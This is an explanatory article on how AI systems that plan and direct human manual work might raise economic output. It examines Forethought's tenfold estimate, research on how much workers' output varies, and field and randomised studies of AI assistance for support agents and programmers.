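# How much could AI raise output by directing workers and running firms better?

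## What is AI-directed labour, and where does the tenfold estimate come from?

AI-directed labour is physical work that people carry out while AI systems plan it, give the instructions and monitor the results. A worker on an assembly line might wear a small camera and an earpiece. An AI system follows the part on the bench through the camera, tells the worker through the earpiece which bolt comes next, and interrupts if the worker reaches for the wrong tray. Other AI systems in the plant set the order of jobs on the line, reorder stock before it runs short and schedule maintenance for a machine that is running hot. Together, these systems do the work of the foreman, the planner and much of the engineering office.

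AI-directed labour features in forecasts of economic growth because it needs better thinking but no new kind of machine. Robots with capable hands are expensive and scarce, but there are already billions of people who can do manual work, and billions of smartphones with cameras and microphones that AI could use to guide them. If a shortage of skill and organisation holds back the typical factory or building site, AI could raise its output well before robots replace its workers.

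Parts of AI-directed labour exist today. Nissan uses AI cameras to monitor how its American factory workers bend and walk, according to Carscoops' *Nissan's AI Cameras Now Watch How American Factory Workers Bend And Walk* (2026). Directing workers has proved harder than monitoring them. Industrial augmented reality, which overlays instructions on what a worker sees, has produced pilot projects that did not spread. Alagusundaram (2026), in *Why Industrial Augmented Reality Pilots Failed To Scale*, argues that the solution depends less on the headset than on software that recognises the equipment, uses its live data and works across a whole fleet of machines.

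### Hands for an AI

The researcher Carl Shulman described a full version of the idea on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. He argued that even in an advanced factory, workers spend most of their paid time looking at things and deciding what to change, and only a limited part moving their hands. If AI took over the looking and deciding, a person with no training in the job could wear a smartphone on a headset and follow instructions from an AI that coached better than any human. Shulman said employers would then value workers more "for their hands than their heads", and skill would stop being scarce.

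Shulman expected output to rise for two reasons. The first was that workers everywhere could move towards rich-country productivity, which Shulman thought could multiply output by five or ten. Average income in the world was about $10,000 a year, while skilled workers in rich countries earned more than $100,000, though part of that difference reflects management posts that only some people can hold. Shulman acknowledged that this view was naive, since it ignores the time it takes to build tools for all those workers. The second reason was that office staff could move to manual work. If physical motion makes up about a tenth of the work people do now, a rich country could expand its supply of manual labour roughly tenfold.

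In this scenario, AI directs human workers only until it has enough machines to control. The workers build robots, partly in converted car factories, and within a year or so the robots outproduce human manual labour.

### The estimate of about ten

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar gave this gap a place in a longer sequence and put more cautious numbers on it. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very capable AI. The "industrial explosion" of the title is a feedback loop in which automated factories build more and better automated factories. Davidson and Hadshar divide it into three stages: AI-directed human labour, then factories in which robots do all the physical work, then nanotechnology, meaning machines on a very small scale that build other structures. In January 2026 Davidson and the philosopher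 Will MacAskill kept the same order in a podcast conversation, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

The tenfold estimate covers only the stage of AI-directed labour. Davidson and Hadshar put that stage first because they expect AI to master thinking tasks before physical ones. Office work produces documents, meeting notes and screen recordings that AI can learn from, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. And once a company has trained a capable AI system, it can run millions of copies straight away, but manufacturers would need years to build millions of humanoid robots, even from a perfect design. During those years, AI could do far more thinking than robots could put to use.

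Davidson and Hadshar describe several ways in which AI could use human workers better. It could give each person specific advice in real time, as in the assembly-line case. It could pool recordings from many workers and find changes that make a whole factory or industry more efficient. On a complicated project, it could track everyone's progress at once and adjust the plan as things change, which no site manager can do. The table below shows how they combine these effects. The middle column, which explains what each factor changes, is not from their work.

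| Factor | What it changes | Increase in physical output |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | What one person gets done in an hour | about 2x |
| Better-run organisations | What a firm gets from its people and equipment | about 3x |
| More manual workers | How many people do physical work | about 2x |
| Total | | about 10x |

The three factors multiply to twelve, which Davidson and Hadshar give as about ten, and they say they are uncertain about the size of each. The figure for workers rests mainly on studies of how much output varies among people in the same job, and the figure for organisations on how much productivity varies among firms. In both cases, they reason that AI direction would bring the average close to today's best. They also allow that AI could push people beyond today's best, since even the most productive worker may fall short of what a human body can do.

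Unlike the others, the last factor raises output by adding workers. If an accountant retrains as a bricklayer, more walls go up, but no bricklayer works any faster. The country gains from the switch only because AI now does the accounts. So doing physical work better raises output sixfold, and having more people do it brings the total to about tenfold. Davidson and Hadshar call the increase "total productivity" when they introduce the estimate and "physical output" in their table, but only "physical output" fits the contribution of the extra workers.

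Shulman's productivity factor of five to ten is fairly close to Forethought's six, but they measure different gaps. Shulman compared poor countries with rich ones. Davidson and Hadshar compared people who do similar work, and firms with other firms, which suits the United States better than the world as a whole. A badly paid labourer in a poor country may be able to gain more than Davidson and Hadshar's factors allow, though bad roads, unreliable power or weak courts could limit that person's output however good the instructions are. The two estimates differ widely on the number of workers, which rises tenfold in Shulman's and doubles in Davidson and Hadshar's.

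### What the estimate takes for granted

Forethought published the piece as a rough research note to get feedback, and warned that its authors had less confidence than usual in the methods and conclusions. The argument depends most on AI thinking being cheap, abundant and about as good as that of the best human experts. The AI would need to do an excellent production engineer's job in millions of workplaces at once, but it would not need to outclass all of humanity.

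The estimate assumes that physical technology stays as it is today, so it excludes gains from anything AI might invent. Workers have the tools, vehicles and buildings that exist now, and AI finds better ways to use them. This assumption also limits the gain, because there are only so many people to direct, and each can work only so well. Davidson and Hadshar expect this stage to enlarge the physical economy by a moderate factor before it reaches those limits, after which further demand would go into robots.

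Firms could in principle adopt AI direction quickly, because it needs only software and cheap sensors, but Davidson and Hadshar note that the actual pace will depend on human adaptability and regulation. Doubling the manual workforce would require the most adaptation. Large numbers of office workers would have to lose the market for their skills and then take physical jobs, rather than retire or live on benefits. It is also unclear what those jobs would pay. Strong demand for manual workers would push wages up, while the influx of new workers would push them down. Pay might also become more equal if AI direction made workers more alike.

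Davidson and Hadshar claim that this gain in output will be possible once AI is capable enough, but they add that it might not be good, since it could deprive people of freedom and other things they value. Someone could accept their claim and still refuse to wear an earpiece that corrects every movement.

### Two bakeries with the same ovens

"Productivity" can mean several ratios, and AI direction could change one of them a lot without changing another. Suppose two bakeries have the same ovens. Each has premises and equipment worth $500,000, pays for 10,000 hours of work a year and buys $200,000 of flour and fuel a year. The first sells $600,000 of bread a year. The second sells $400,000 because it burns some batches, bakes too much on Mondays and runs out on Saturdays.

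*Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. It comes to $60 in the first bakery and $40 in the second. *Capital productivity* is yearly value added per unit of physical capital, where physical capital means buildings, machines and infrastructure, and value added means sales minus the cost of bought-in materials. The first bakery adds $400,000 of value with $500,000 of capital, a ratio of 0.8, and the second manages 0.4. *Total factor productivity*, or TFP, is output relative to all the measured inputs together. The two bakeries use identical amounts of labour, capital and materials, so the first has one and a half times the TFP of the second. (On value added the same gap looks like a factor of two, because the same flour bill comes off both sales figures. Anyone who compares studies of firms has to check which kind of output the researchers measured.)

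TFP comes closest to measuring what people mean by a well-run business. If the second bakery bought a machine that shapes dough, its labour productivity, or sales per hour of work, would rise even if its bakers worked no better than before. TFP counts the machine as an input, so the effect of new equipment is not mistaken for good management.

Capital productivity can also change while labour productivity stays the same. Suppose the first bakery adds a night shift, as large and as good as the day shift, and finds buyers for the extra bread. Labour productivity stays at $60 an hour, since sales and hours have both doubled. But the same ovens now yield $800,000 of value added a year, so capital productivity rises from 0.8 to 1.6. A firm whose machines stand idle for part of the day can therefore get far more out of them without any worker becoming more productive.

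Researchers mostly use two measures of how much productivity varies across a whole group. The *90–10 ratio* is productivity at the 90th percentile divided by productivity at the 10th. If the first bakery did better than 90 per cent of the bakeries in its country and the second better than only 10 per cent, the ratio for TFP would be 1.5. An average bakery would gain less than this by catching up with the first, because it starts between the two. The *standard deviation*, or SD, is the usual measure of spread around an average, and for workers it is given below as a percentage of average output. If bakers shape 100 loaves an hour on average, with an SD of 15 per cent, and their output follows the bell curve, about two-thirds of them shape between 85 and 115 loaves an hour, and about one in 44 shapes more than 130.

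### A higher level or faster growth

Forethought calls the tenfold rise a one-time gain, which lifts the level of output but does not by itself keep compounding. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year needs about 116 years to become ten times as large. If AI direction delivered the tenfold rise, the economy would gain 116 years' worth of growth and then go on growing at 2 per cent. If its growth rate rose to 20 per cent instead, output would be ten times as large after about 13 years and a hundred times as large after about 25, and it would keep growing at that rate until something else limited it.

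A one-time gain can look just like faster growth while it is happening, because firms would not all change in the same year. A tenfold rise spread over a decade means growth of about 26 per cent a year, far above anything a large economy has sustained. The extra growth would stop once most workers and firms had caught up with the best.

A one-time gain can permanently change the growth rate in one way, by raising the productivity of capital. For example, a factory that makes the kind of machines it uses might produce $5 million of new machines a year from $10 million of existing ones, after wear and other costs. It would need two years to produce as much capital again. If better direction doubled its yearly output, it would need one year, and this would remain true as the factory grew, as long as the owners kept reinvesting its output. Davidson and Hadshar apply part of their estimated gains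 in this way when they argue that automated capital could double in about a year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates a similar pace for a fully automated economy.

The estimate depends on how wide the gaps are between average and excellent workers and firms in a fair comparison, how much of those gaps AI can close, and which of the gains make capital reproduce faster. Some of the gaps may come from strength, equipment, location or luck, which instructions can't supply. Some gains also raise output without making capital reproduce faster. For example, a bricklayer who lays twice as many bricks raises output, but the bricks still take as long to fire in the kiln.

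## How much more do the best workers produce than the average?

In simple manual jobs, a worker who outperforms nine-tenths of the others produces about a quarter more than the average, and the best worker in several hundred produces about 60 per cent more. The gaps are wider in jobs that demand more thought. Most of the evidence comes from psychologists who study hiring, who measure these gaps because an aptitude test is worth little to an employer if all workers produce about the same amount.

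### Counting output

Industrial psychologists were counting the output of silk weavers by 1920, and later counted that of butter wrappers, chocolate dippers and coil winders. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter used workplace records of this kind in *Individual Differences in Productivity* (1983) to estimate that the standard deviation of workers' output in simple jobs is about 20 per cent of the average.

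In *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (1990), Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch examined whether the spread in workers' output depends on the job. They graded jobs by how much information a worker has to process. The standard deviation of output was about 19 per cent of the average in low-complexity jobs, 32 per cent in medium-complexity jobs and 48 per cent in high-complexity jobs. Those figures exclude sales staff, whose output varied considerably more.

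Hunter and colleagues corrected raw output records for two distortions. The first is measurement error, which makes workers look more different than they are. Someone with a cold or a jammed machine in the week of the count will look slow, and someone with an easy batch will look fast. Researchers can estimate how much of the spread lasts by checking whether the same people produce more in other weeks. If one week's figures correlate with another's at 0.75, for example, the lasting SD is the observed SD times the square root of 0.75, so an SD of 22 per cent shrinks to 19.

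Selection has the opposite effect. Firms turn away some applicants and dismiss some of the slowest workers, so their employees resemble each other more than the applicants did. Correcting for selection gives an estimate of how much output would vary if firms had hired everyone who applied.

When estimating the gains from AI direction, it makes sense to correct for measurement error, because instructions can't pass on a worker's good luck. The correction for selection is less suitable because AI would mostly direct people firms have already hired. That correction would be more relevant if many office workers moved into manual jobs, as the tenfold estimate assumes, because firms would then hire people they now turn away.

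A National Academies committee judged that Hunter had overestimated how much workers' output varies. In the 1980s the US Department of Labor was promoting an aptitude test for people who found work through the public employment service, and Hunter estimated that employers could gain about $80 billion a year from it. In *Evaluation of Economic Claims* (1989), the committee thought $1.5 billion to $10 billion more plausible, partly because it assumed a smaller spread of output. Hunter had used an SD of 40 per cent of wages, which relied on supervisors' guesses about what budget analysts and computer programmers were worth. Six field studies of the kind of job the service filled, such as grocery clerk, nurse's aide and drill-press operator, gave SDs of 10 to 25 per cent, averaging 16. The committee settled on about 20 per cent. Hunter and Schmidt had meanwhile lowered their own figure for simple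 jobs from 20 per cent to 15, and two years later they published the 19 per cent figure.

The committee also rejected Hunter's corrections for measurement error and selection, though it was discussing the link between test scores and output rather than the spread of output. It pointed out that Hunter was inconsistent in correcting for selection while treating existing hiring methods as no better than chance, since selection would then have left nothing to correct.

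More importantly for AI, the committee also pointed out that better hiring can raise a whole economy's output only by matching people to jobs that suit them. The economy has to employ nearly everyone, so the workers one firm rejects end up at another. Directing workers with AI could avoid this limit, since it would improve the workers a country already has instead of moving them around. But the hiring studies only measured the gaps between workers and didn't test ways to close them.

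### From a spread of 20 per cent to a factor of two

Forethought based its factor of two for workers mainly on two studies of output within firms. It took the SD of 20 per cent from Schmidt and Hunter's 1983 work, assumed a bell curve, and considered a worker three SDs above the mean, who would produce 1 + 3 × 0.20 = 1.6 times the average. Forethought places this worker at the 99.97th percentile, but three SDs above the mean is the 99.87th, or the best one in about 740. The error makes little difference, because a worker at the 99.97th percentile would produce about 1.7 times the average.

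The other study, *It does not matter how hard you work* (Sheveleva, Jones and Harris, 2023), analysed records from a large British retailer's warehouse, where staff unpack deliveries and put the products into storage. An electronic system timed 2.6 million of these transfers by 540 workers over 230 days. The workers all used the same technology, worked independently and earned a bonus if they beat a set threshold. Because the system recorded who handled which product, Sheveleva and colleagues could estimate how fast each person would be on a product of average difficulty. A worker at the 90th percentile was 1.9 times as fast as one at the 10th.

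Forethought gives the same figure, 1.9, for a worker three SDs above the average. This is a different comparison, so the match seems to be a coincidence. The warehouse data support this figure too. Workers' speeds had an SD of 0.22 on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal percentage differences, so a worker three SDs above the average is e^0.66, or 1.93, times as fast as the average.

Forethought also notes that American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour. This is weaker evidence, because labourers' pay also depends on the city, the employer and the union, and the top of the range is twice the bottom but only a third above the middle. From all this evidence, Forethought concludes that the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. It uses 2 in its estimate, partly to allow for AI raising workers' output above today's best.

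The gain depends heavily on the target. Output would rise by a factor of 1.6 only if the average worker matched the best one in 740. A trainer would more likely aim for the level of a good worker, such as one at the 90th percentile. That level is 1.28 SDs above the mean, so with an SD of 20 per cent, bringing the average worker up to it would raise output by a factor of 1.26. The table below applies both targets to each measured spread. The factors in the last two columns are calculated from the SDs and assume a bell curve, on a logarithmic scale for the warehouse.

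| Jobs | SD of output | Average rises to the 90th percentile | Average rises by three SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six field studies of simple jobs (percentage of wages) | 16% | 1.21x | 1.48x |
| Low complexity | 19% | 1.24x | 1.57x |
| Simple jobs, Schmidt and Hunter's figure of 1983 | 20% | 1.26x | 1.60x |
| Warehouse unpacking | 22% | 1.33x | 1.93x |
| Medium complexity | 32% | 1.41x | 1.96x |
| High complexity | 48% | 1.62x | 2.44x |

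If AI can make the average worker as good as the best one in 740, it could roughly double output per worker in medium-complexity jobs, which probably include many skilled trades. A doubling is hard to justify for simple jobs, where the SD is 20 per cent. A worker who produces twice the average is then five SDs above it, and on a bell curve only about one person in 3.5 million is that good. The bell curve is a doubtful fit for the most complex jobs, because an SD of 48 per cent implies that about one worker in 50 produces less than nothing.

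### Bell curve or heavy tail?

The researcher David Manheim raised a different objection to the bell curve, arguing that output is more likely to follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common. If the best workers are many times better than the average, an estimate that assumes a bell curve could be far too low.

Elsewhere in the same piece, Forethought estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. It assumes that good direction would make the robot twice as productive as an average labourer, not counting the extra hours it could work. It cites *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) and says the paper's data show workers at one, two and three standard deviations producing 2, 7 and 25 times as much as the median. If manual workers differed that much, AI direction might raise output far more than twofold.

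O'Boyle and Aguinis tested the common assumption that performance follows a bell curve. They collected 198 samples, covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. For each sample, they compared the fit of a bell curve with that of a power law, a distribution in which a few people account for much of the total. The power law fitted better in 186 samples. They left out supervisors' ratings because many firms train supervisors to grade on a curve, which would produce a bell shape however performance was actually distributed.

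The 2, 7 and 25 are differences in the number of articles published by the academics in this collection, not multiples. O'Boyle and Aguinis counted how many articles each of 490,185 researchers had published in the five leading journals of their field over nine and a half years. A researcher at the 84th percentile, which corresponds to one SD above the mean on a bell curve, had published two more articles than the median researcher. At the percentiles that correspond to two and three SDs, the differences were seven and 25 articles. The median researcher had probably published one article, since the sample excluded people with none and about two-thirds of it fell below the mean of 1.9. If so, the multiples are even larger, at about 3, 8 and 26. But they measure success in getting into leading journals, which is a poor guide to productivity in jobs such as bricklaying.

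Joel Beck, Alexander Beatty and Paul Sackett replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014) that the way researchers count performance can create the tail. They listed seven conditions that a measure has to meet before anyone can use it to infer the shape. It must:

- reflect what people actually do
- combine many actions
- include weak performers as well as strong ones
- capture the full range of performance
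- cover a fixed period
- compare people in similar jobs
- be free of distortion by people's motives

Beck, Beatty and Sackett then looked at data from workplaces, laboratories, athletics and computer simulations. The bell curve fitted better where the measures came closer to meeting these conditions, and the skewed distribution fitted better where they fell short.

Several of the measures in *The Best and the Rest* capture output imperfectly. A count of award nominations leaves out every actor who never received one. Career points in basketball depend on how long a player lasts as well as on skill, so a modest difference in ability can produce a huge difference in the total. To check whether long careers explained their result, O'Boyle and Aguinis looked at single teams over a single season, and the power law still fitted better in 84 of 94 cases. But these samples contained only 9 to 30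 players each, and some players spend far more time on the field than their teammates.

Aguinis later found less support for the power law. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) compared seven distributions across 229 samples and found that a pure power law fit best in only 2 per cent of them. In 75 per cent, the best fit had an exponential tail, which is heavier than the bell curve's but much thinner than a power law's. This result depends on rules that break ties in favour of simpler distributions. Without those rules, no distribution was clearly best in 59 per cent of the samples.

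Thirty-two of the samples came from ordinary jobs, including bank tellers, call-centre staff, typists, grocery checkers and people who assemble electrical fixtures. A bell curve was the best fit in 11 of these 32, but in none of the 197 samples of researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. Joo and colleagues attribute the bell shape to forces that make workers more alike, such as uniform production targets on an assembly line. O'Boyle and Aguinis had similarly suggested that farm, factory and construction work may best fit a bell curve, because assembly lines, quotas and union limits keep most workers close to the average.

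A heavy tail can appear in manual work without any extraordinary workers. In the warehouse records, the speeds of single transfers had a long upper tail, with a 90–10 ratio of 7.8. When Sheveleva and colleagues separated the effect of the worker from that of the product, the ratio between workers was only 1.9. Most of the tail arose because some products are much quicker to unpack than others.

The shape of the distribution matters less if the aim is to raise workers to a modestly higher level. Suppose output has an SD of 20 per cent of the average, nobody produces less than 80 per cent of the average, and the number of workers falls exponentially above that level. The worker at the 90th percentile would produce 1.26 times the average, just as under the bell curve. The best worker in 740 would produce 2.1 times the average, compared with 1.6 under the bell curve. Manheim's objection therefore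 matters only if AI can bring ordinary workers up to the level of the rarest ones, which depends on whether the rarest workers have something that AI can pass on.

### What instruction could pass on

Some workers produce more because they get easier work or better equipment. In the warehouse, the product accounted for about half of the variation in speed, and the worker for about 12 per cent. An average worker was 4.6 times as fast on an easy product as on a hard one. Managers worried that employees were trying to influence which products the delivery drivers brought them. AI can't give everyone the easy products, because somebody has to unpack the hard ones. It could match people to products better, since some workers in the warehouse seem to have been relatively good with particular items, but the gain is likely to be much smaller than 4.6-fold.

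Differences in assignments may also inflate the older figures. Studies of worker output typically don't record who got which task, as Sheveleva and colleagues point out. The correction for measurement error removes the effect of getting an easy batch one week, but not the effect of always getting the best machine. A worker can also look more productive because their employer is well run, in which case part of the gap between workers is a gap between firms.

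Effort explains another part of the gap. Edward Lazear (2000) found that when an American windscreen-replacement company switched from hourly wages to piece rates, output per fitter rose, partly because the same people worked faster and partly because the company attracted and kept faster ones. Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti (2009) found that supermarket cashiers worked faster when a fast colleague joined the shift, but only if that colleague could see them. Watching a fast colleague who couldn't see them didn't speed them up, which suggests that they were trying harder rather than learning better technique.

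The fitters and cashiers who sped up apparently already knew how to work faster. An AI system that watched them might have a similar effect, but through pressure rather than better instructions, and people might tire or quit. Incentives also don't seem to make workers' output more equal, since it varies about as much among people on piece rates as among people on hourly pay, after correcting for measurement error.

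Workers also hold each other back. O'Boyle and Aguinis cite the Hawthorne studies of an American factory in the 1920s and 1930s as evidence that workers bullied and excluded colleagues who exceeded the group's accepted level of output. Where such norms exist, the fastest workers slow down to avoid trouble, so the measured gap is smaller than the difference in what people can do. Instructions through an earpiece on how to work faster would not help someone who is working slowly on purpose.

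Strength, stamina and dexterity are even harder to transfer. AI could show a worker how to lift with less strain or arrange parts within easier reach, but it could not make a clumsy worker dexterous.

That leaves knowledge and method, which AI should be able to pass on. Hunter and colleagues found that the gap between workers grows with the amount of information a job involves. This suggests that thinking accounts for much of the gap in complex jobs, since differences in strength or keenness alone would give no obvious reason for it to grow this way. An electrician who finds faults quickly mostly knows where to look, and an AI with a camera could tell a slower colleague to look there too. But in a very simple job, most people learn the method within days and then differ largely in speed and willingness, so direction may add least in the jobs that are easiest to direct.

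Suppose, as an illustration, that knowledge and method account for half of the variance in output (the square of the SD), though the share probably varies a great deal between jobs. In a simple job with an SD of 20 per cent, differences in knowledge and method alone would then produce an SD of about 14 per cent. If AI gave the average worker the know-how of someone at the 90th percentile for knowledge and method, output would rise by about 18 per cent. With the know-how of the best one in 740, it would rise by about 42 per cent. In a medium-complexity job, the same assumptions give gains of 29 and 68 per cent.

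AI assistance has already narrowed the gaps between workers in some office jobs, but AI direction could also raise workers above the level of today's best. For example, one bricklayer may set out a wall fastest, another may waste the least mortar, and a third may rarely have to redo a corner. An AI that had watched all three could teach each of them the methods of the other two. If those methods work together, all three could become faster than any of them was before.

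## What has AI assistance done to output in office and service jobs?

In studies that followed office and service workers for weeks or months, AI assistance usually raised output by between 0% and 25%. Estimates for programmers and AI researchers who use recent AI models go as high as 2.5 times, but those depend on self-reports or economic models. Some of these jobs already resemble AI-directed labour, because an AI suggests what the worker should say or write at each step.

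### Copying the best support agents

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents who answer technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most of them work in the Philippines. The agents received a tool that used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. The tool's developer trained the model further on past chats and their outcomes, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. During live chats, the tool suggested replies that agents could send, edit or ignore.

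The best agents have habits that are hard to write down in a manual. For example, they ask more questions before they propose a fix, so they waste less time solving the wrong problem. A language model can learn such a habit from thousands of examples, even if nobody has described it, and then prompt other agents to behave the same way.

The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because only two people ran the training sessions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare agents who had just received the tool with agents still waiting. The tool raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 0.30, or 15 per cent. Managers decided who got it first, so this was not a true experiment. However, a small pilot with randomly chosen agents gave similar results.

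The weakest fifth of agents solved 36 per cent more problems per hour, while the strongest fifth solved no more than before. The weakest fifth gained about 0.5 problems an hour, which implies a rise from about 1.4 to 1.9, just short of the average of 2.0 before the tool arrived. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

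Workers kept some of the improvement when they lost access to the tool. During breakdowns, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than before they got it, though breakdowns were rare and the estimate is rough. Only agents who had followed its suggestions closely kept this benefit.

Agents followed only 38 per cent of the suggestions. Those who followed the most in their first month raised their output by close to 25 per cent, and those who followed the fewest raised it by about 10 per cent. An employer who made the advice compulsory might therefore raise output by more than 15 per cent on average, unless the agents who ignored the advice had good reasons for doing so.

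### Why copying has a ceiling

Suppose the average agent in a call centre solves two problems an hour and the best agent solves three. A tool that passed on the best agent's methods perfectly could raise average output by at most half. In simple manual jobs, copying a worker at the 90th percentile would add only about a quarter to output.

The best workers also have little to gain from a tool that suggests their own methods. In the support study, the strongest agents solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems once they had the tool, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. These agents may have accepted adequate suggestions when they could have thought of better replies. That could eventually worsen the suggestions other agents get, because the developer kept training the tool on top agents' chats.

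AI can raise the best human's output only if it is better than that person at some part of the job. It often isn't yet better at complete pieces of office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six current models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. But AI may still raise the best human's output by doing part of a task faster, such as writing a first draft in seconds.

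### Faster chats, same problems

AI assistance can change the time a task takes, output per worker and quality by different amounts. In the support study, the average chat became 8.5 per cent shorter, which by itself would let an agent handle about 9 per cent more chats. Output rose by more than that, 15 per cent, mainly because agents also handled more chats at once. Quality hardly changed on average.

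A randomised experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online shopping company, produced a different mix of results. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed four weeks in early 2024 when Alibaba gave an AI assistant to about half of 5,940 customer-service agents, all of whom had been in the job for less than a year. The assistant, which used Alibaba's Qwen language models, suggested what the customer's problem was and what the agent could do about it.

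Agents with the assistant took 7.9 per cent less time to identify the problem, but their chats were only 1.1 per cent shorter. One reason is that they used its suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that full use would cut the time to identify the problem by 27.6 per cent and the length of the chat by 4.1 per cent. Identifying the problem takes about 36 seconds of a chat that lasts nearly eight minutes, so even a large saving there shortens the chat only slightly.

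Customers gave slightly better ratings when the agent had the assistant, by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. But they came back with the same problem just as often. Across all chats, 38 per cent led to another contact about the same issue within three days. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant didn't change what agents were allowed to offer. If the rules forbid a refund, a quicker and politer refusal doesn't solve the customer's problem. AI direction in a warehouse or on a building site would run into the same difficulty wherever a rule, a missing part or an absent decision-maker causes the delay.

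As in the earlier study, weaker agents benefited most. Customer ratings rose by about 0.8 points for the bottom fifth of agents and fell by about 0.3 for the top fifth. Customers of the top fifth also came back slightly more often. These top agents spent longer away from each customer and replied more slowly, so Ni and colleagues think the assistant led them to handle more chats at once.

However, the figures for the bottom and top fifths may be exaggerated. Some agents were in the bottom fifth only because they'd had an unlucky month, and their ratings would have recovered without AI. Comparing assisted agents with unassisted agents from the same fifth should remove this recovery from the estimate. But the estimated gain of 0.81 is about as large as the entire rise in the assisted agents' ratings, from 2.18 to 2.98, which suggests the estimate still includes it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues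 checked their data for the same problem and found no strong sign of it.

### When AI narrows gaps and when it widens them

AI can also narrow gaps between people with different amounts of education. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem in late 2025. Participants read several documents, then wrote an email to a fictional boss, diagnosing the problem and proposing a solution. Some, chosen at random, had an assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

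Without AI, the better-educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less-educated group. With AI, the gap shrank by about three-quarters, to 0.14. AI raised the less-educated group's scores by 1.24 standard deviations, more than twice the original gap. With GPT-4.1, they wrote much better emails than better-educated people who worked alone. AI did more than pass on the habits of the better educated, but this result is about the quality of one 20-minute task, not a whole job.

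When participants then answered questions without AI, part of the gap came back. Less-educated people who had used the assistant scored 0.20 standard deviations below better-educated people who had used it, but still did a little better than less-educated people who had never had the assistant.

In other experiments the gains have depended on how well people use AI. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked 179 students to spend three days teaching themselves how language models work, either with ChatGPT or with ordinary resources such as textbooks and videos. ChatGPT helped on average, but students who were good at questioning it and checking its answers gained a lot, while those who were bad at this gained little or lost out. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who would benefit. Giving beginners a map of the topics to study made their results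 more equal.

Cruces and colleagues list earlier studies with similarly mixed results. Among 758 management consultants, AI improved the work of the weaker half by about 43 per cent and the stronger half by 17 per cent. But among more than 160,000 software developers, the gains went mostly to experienced people, and AI advice to Kenyan entrepreneurs helped the strong ones and hurt the weak ones.

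One explanation that fits most of these results is that AI narrows gaps between workers when it gives weaker workers something they lack and can use as is. A new support agent, for example, can send a suggested reply without knowing why it works. AI widens gaps when people have to decide what to ask for, choose among suggestions or notice mistakes, because those skills vary too. A beginning programmer may accept code because it runs today, when an experienced one could see that it will fail next month.

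AI direction of manual work would probably narrow the gaps between workers in most cases, since an instruction to tighten a particular bolt leaves little to interpret. The gaps would widen if the AI made frequent errors, because workers who could spot a bad instruction would be more valuable.

### Programmers with and without AI

Software developers have taken part in some of the most careful trials, and the results have changed as the tools have improved. METR (2025), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use the AI tools of early 2025, even though they believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

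That result was less certain than it first looked. A reanalysis in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reproduces the 19 per cent slowdown, but shows that a simpler method gives 34 per cent, as METR had also reported. The margin of error, when calculated with a method suited to so few developers, barely includes zero.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Those ten now took 18 per cent less time when they could use AI, and the 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less (METR 2026). Neither result is statistically distinguishable from zero. METR thinks both figures probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and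 20 hours without it.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) suggests that these missing tasks might have shown a larger speed-up. The average speed-up across the trial was 6 per cent, but 12 per cent for tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

METR has since compared two AI models. In its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. People with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot can't show how much faster either group was than people without AI, and it covers a single task with an easily measured goal.

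### More code, but not as much more software

Coding agents carry out programming jobs with little supervision. Because they do much of the work themselves, they can raise a worker's output above what even the fastest human could produce alone, which copying a colleague's methods could not do. Epoch AI examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that on a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that AI models estimated would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI.

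Average gains are much smaller. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026. Engineers who adopted coding agents merged about 24 per cent more pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for approval) than they otherwise would have. The engineers chose whether to use the agents, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. They already had older AI tools, so the 24 per cent excludes any gains from those tools.

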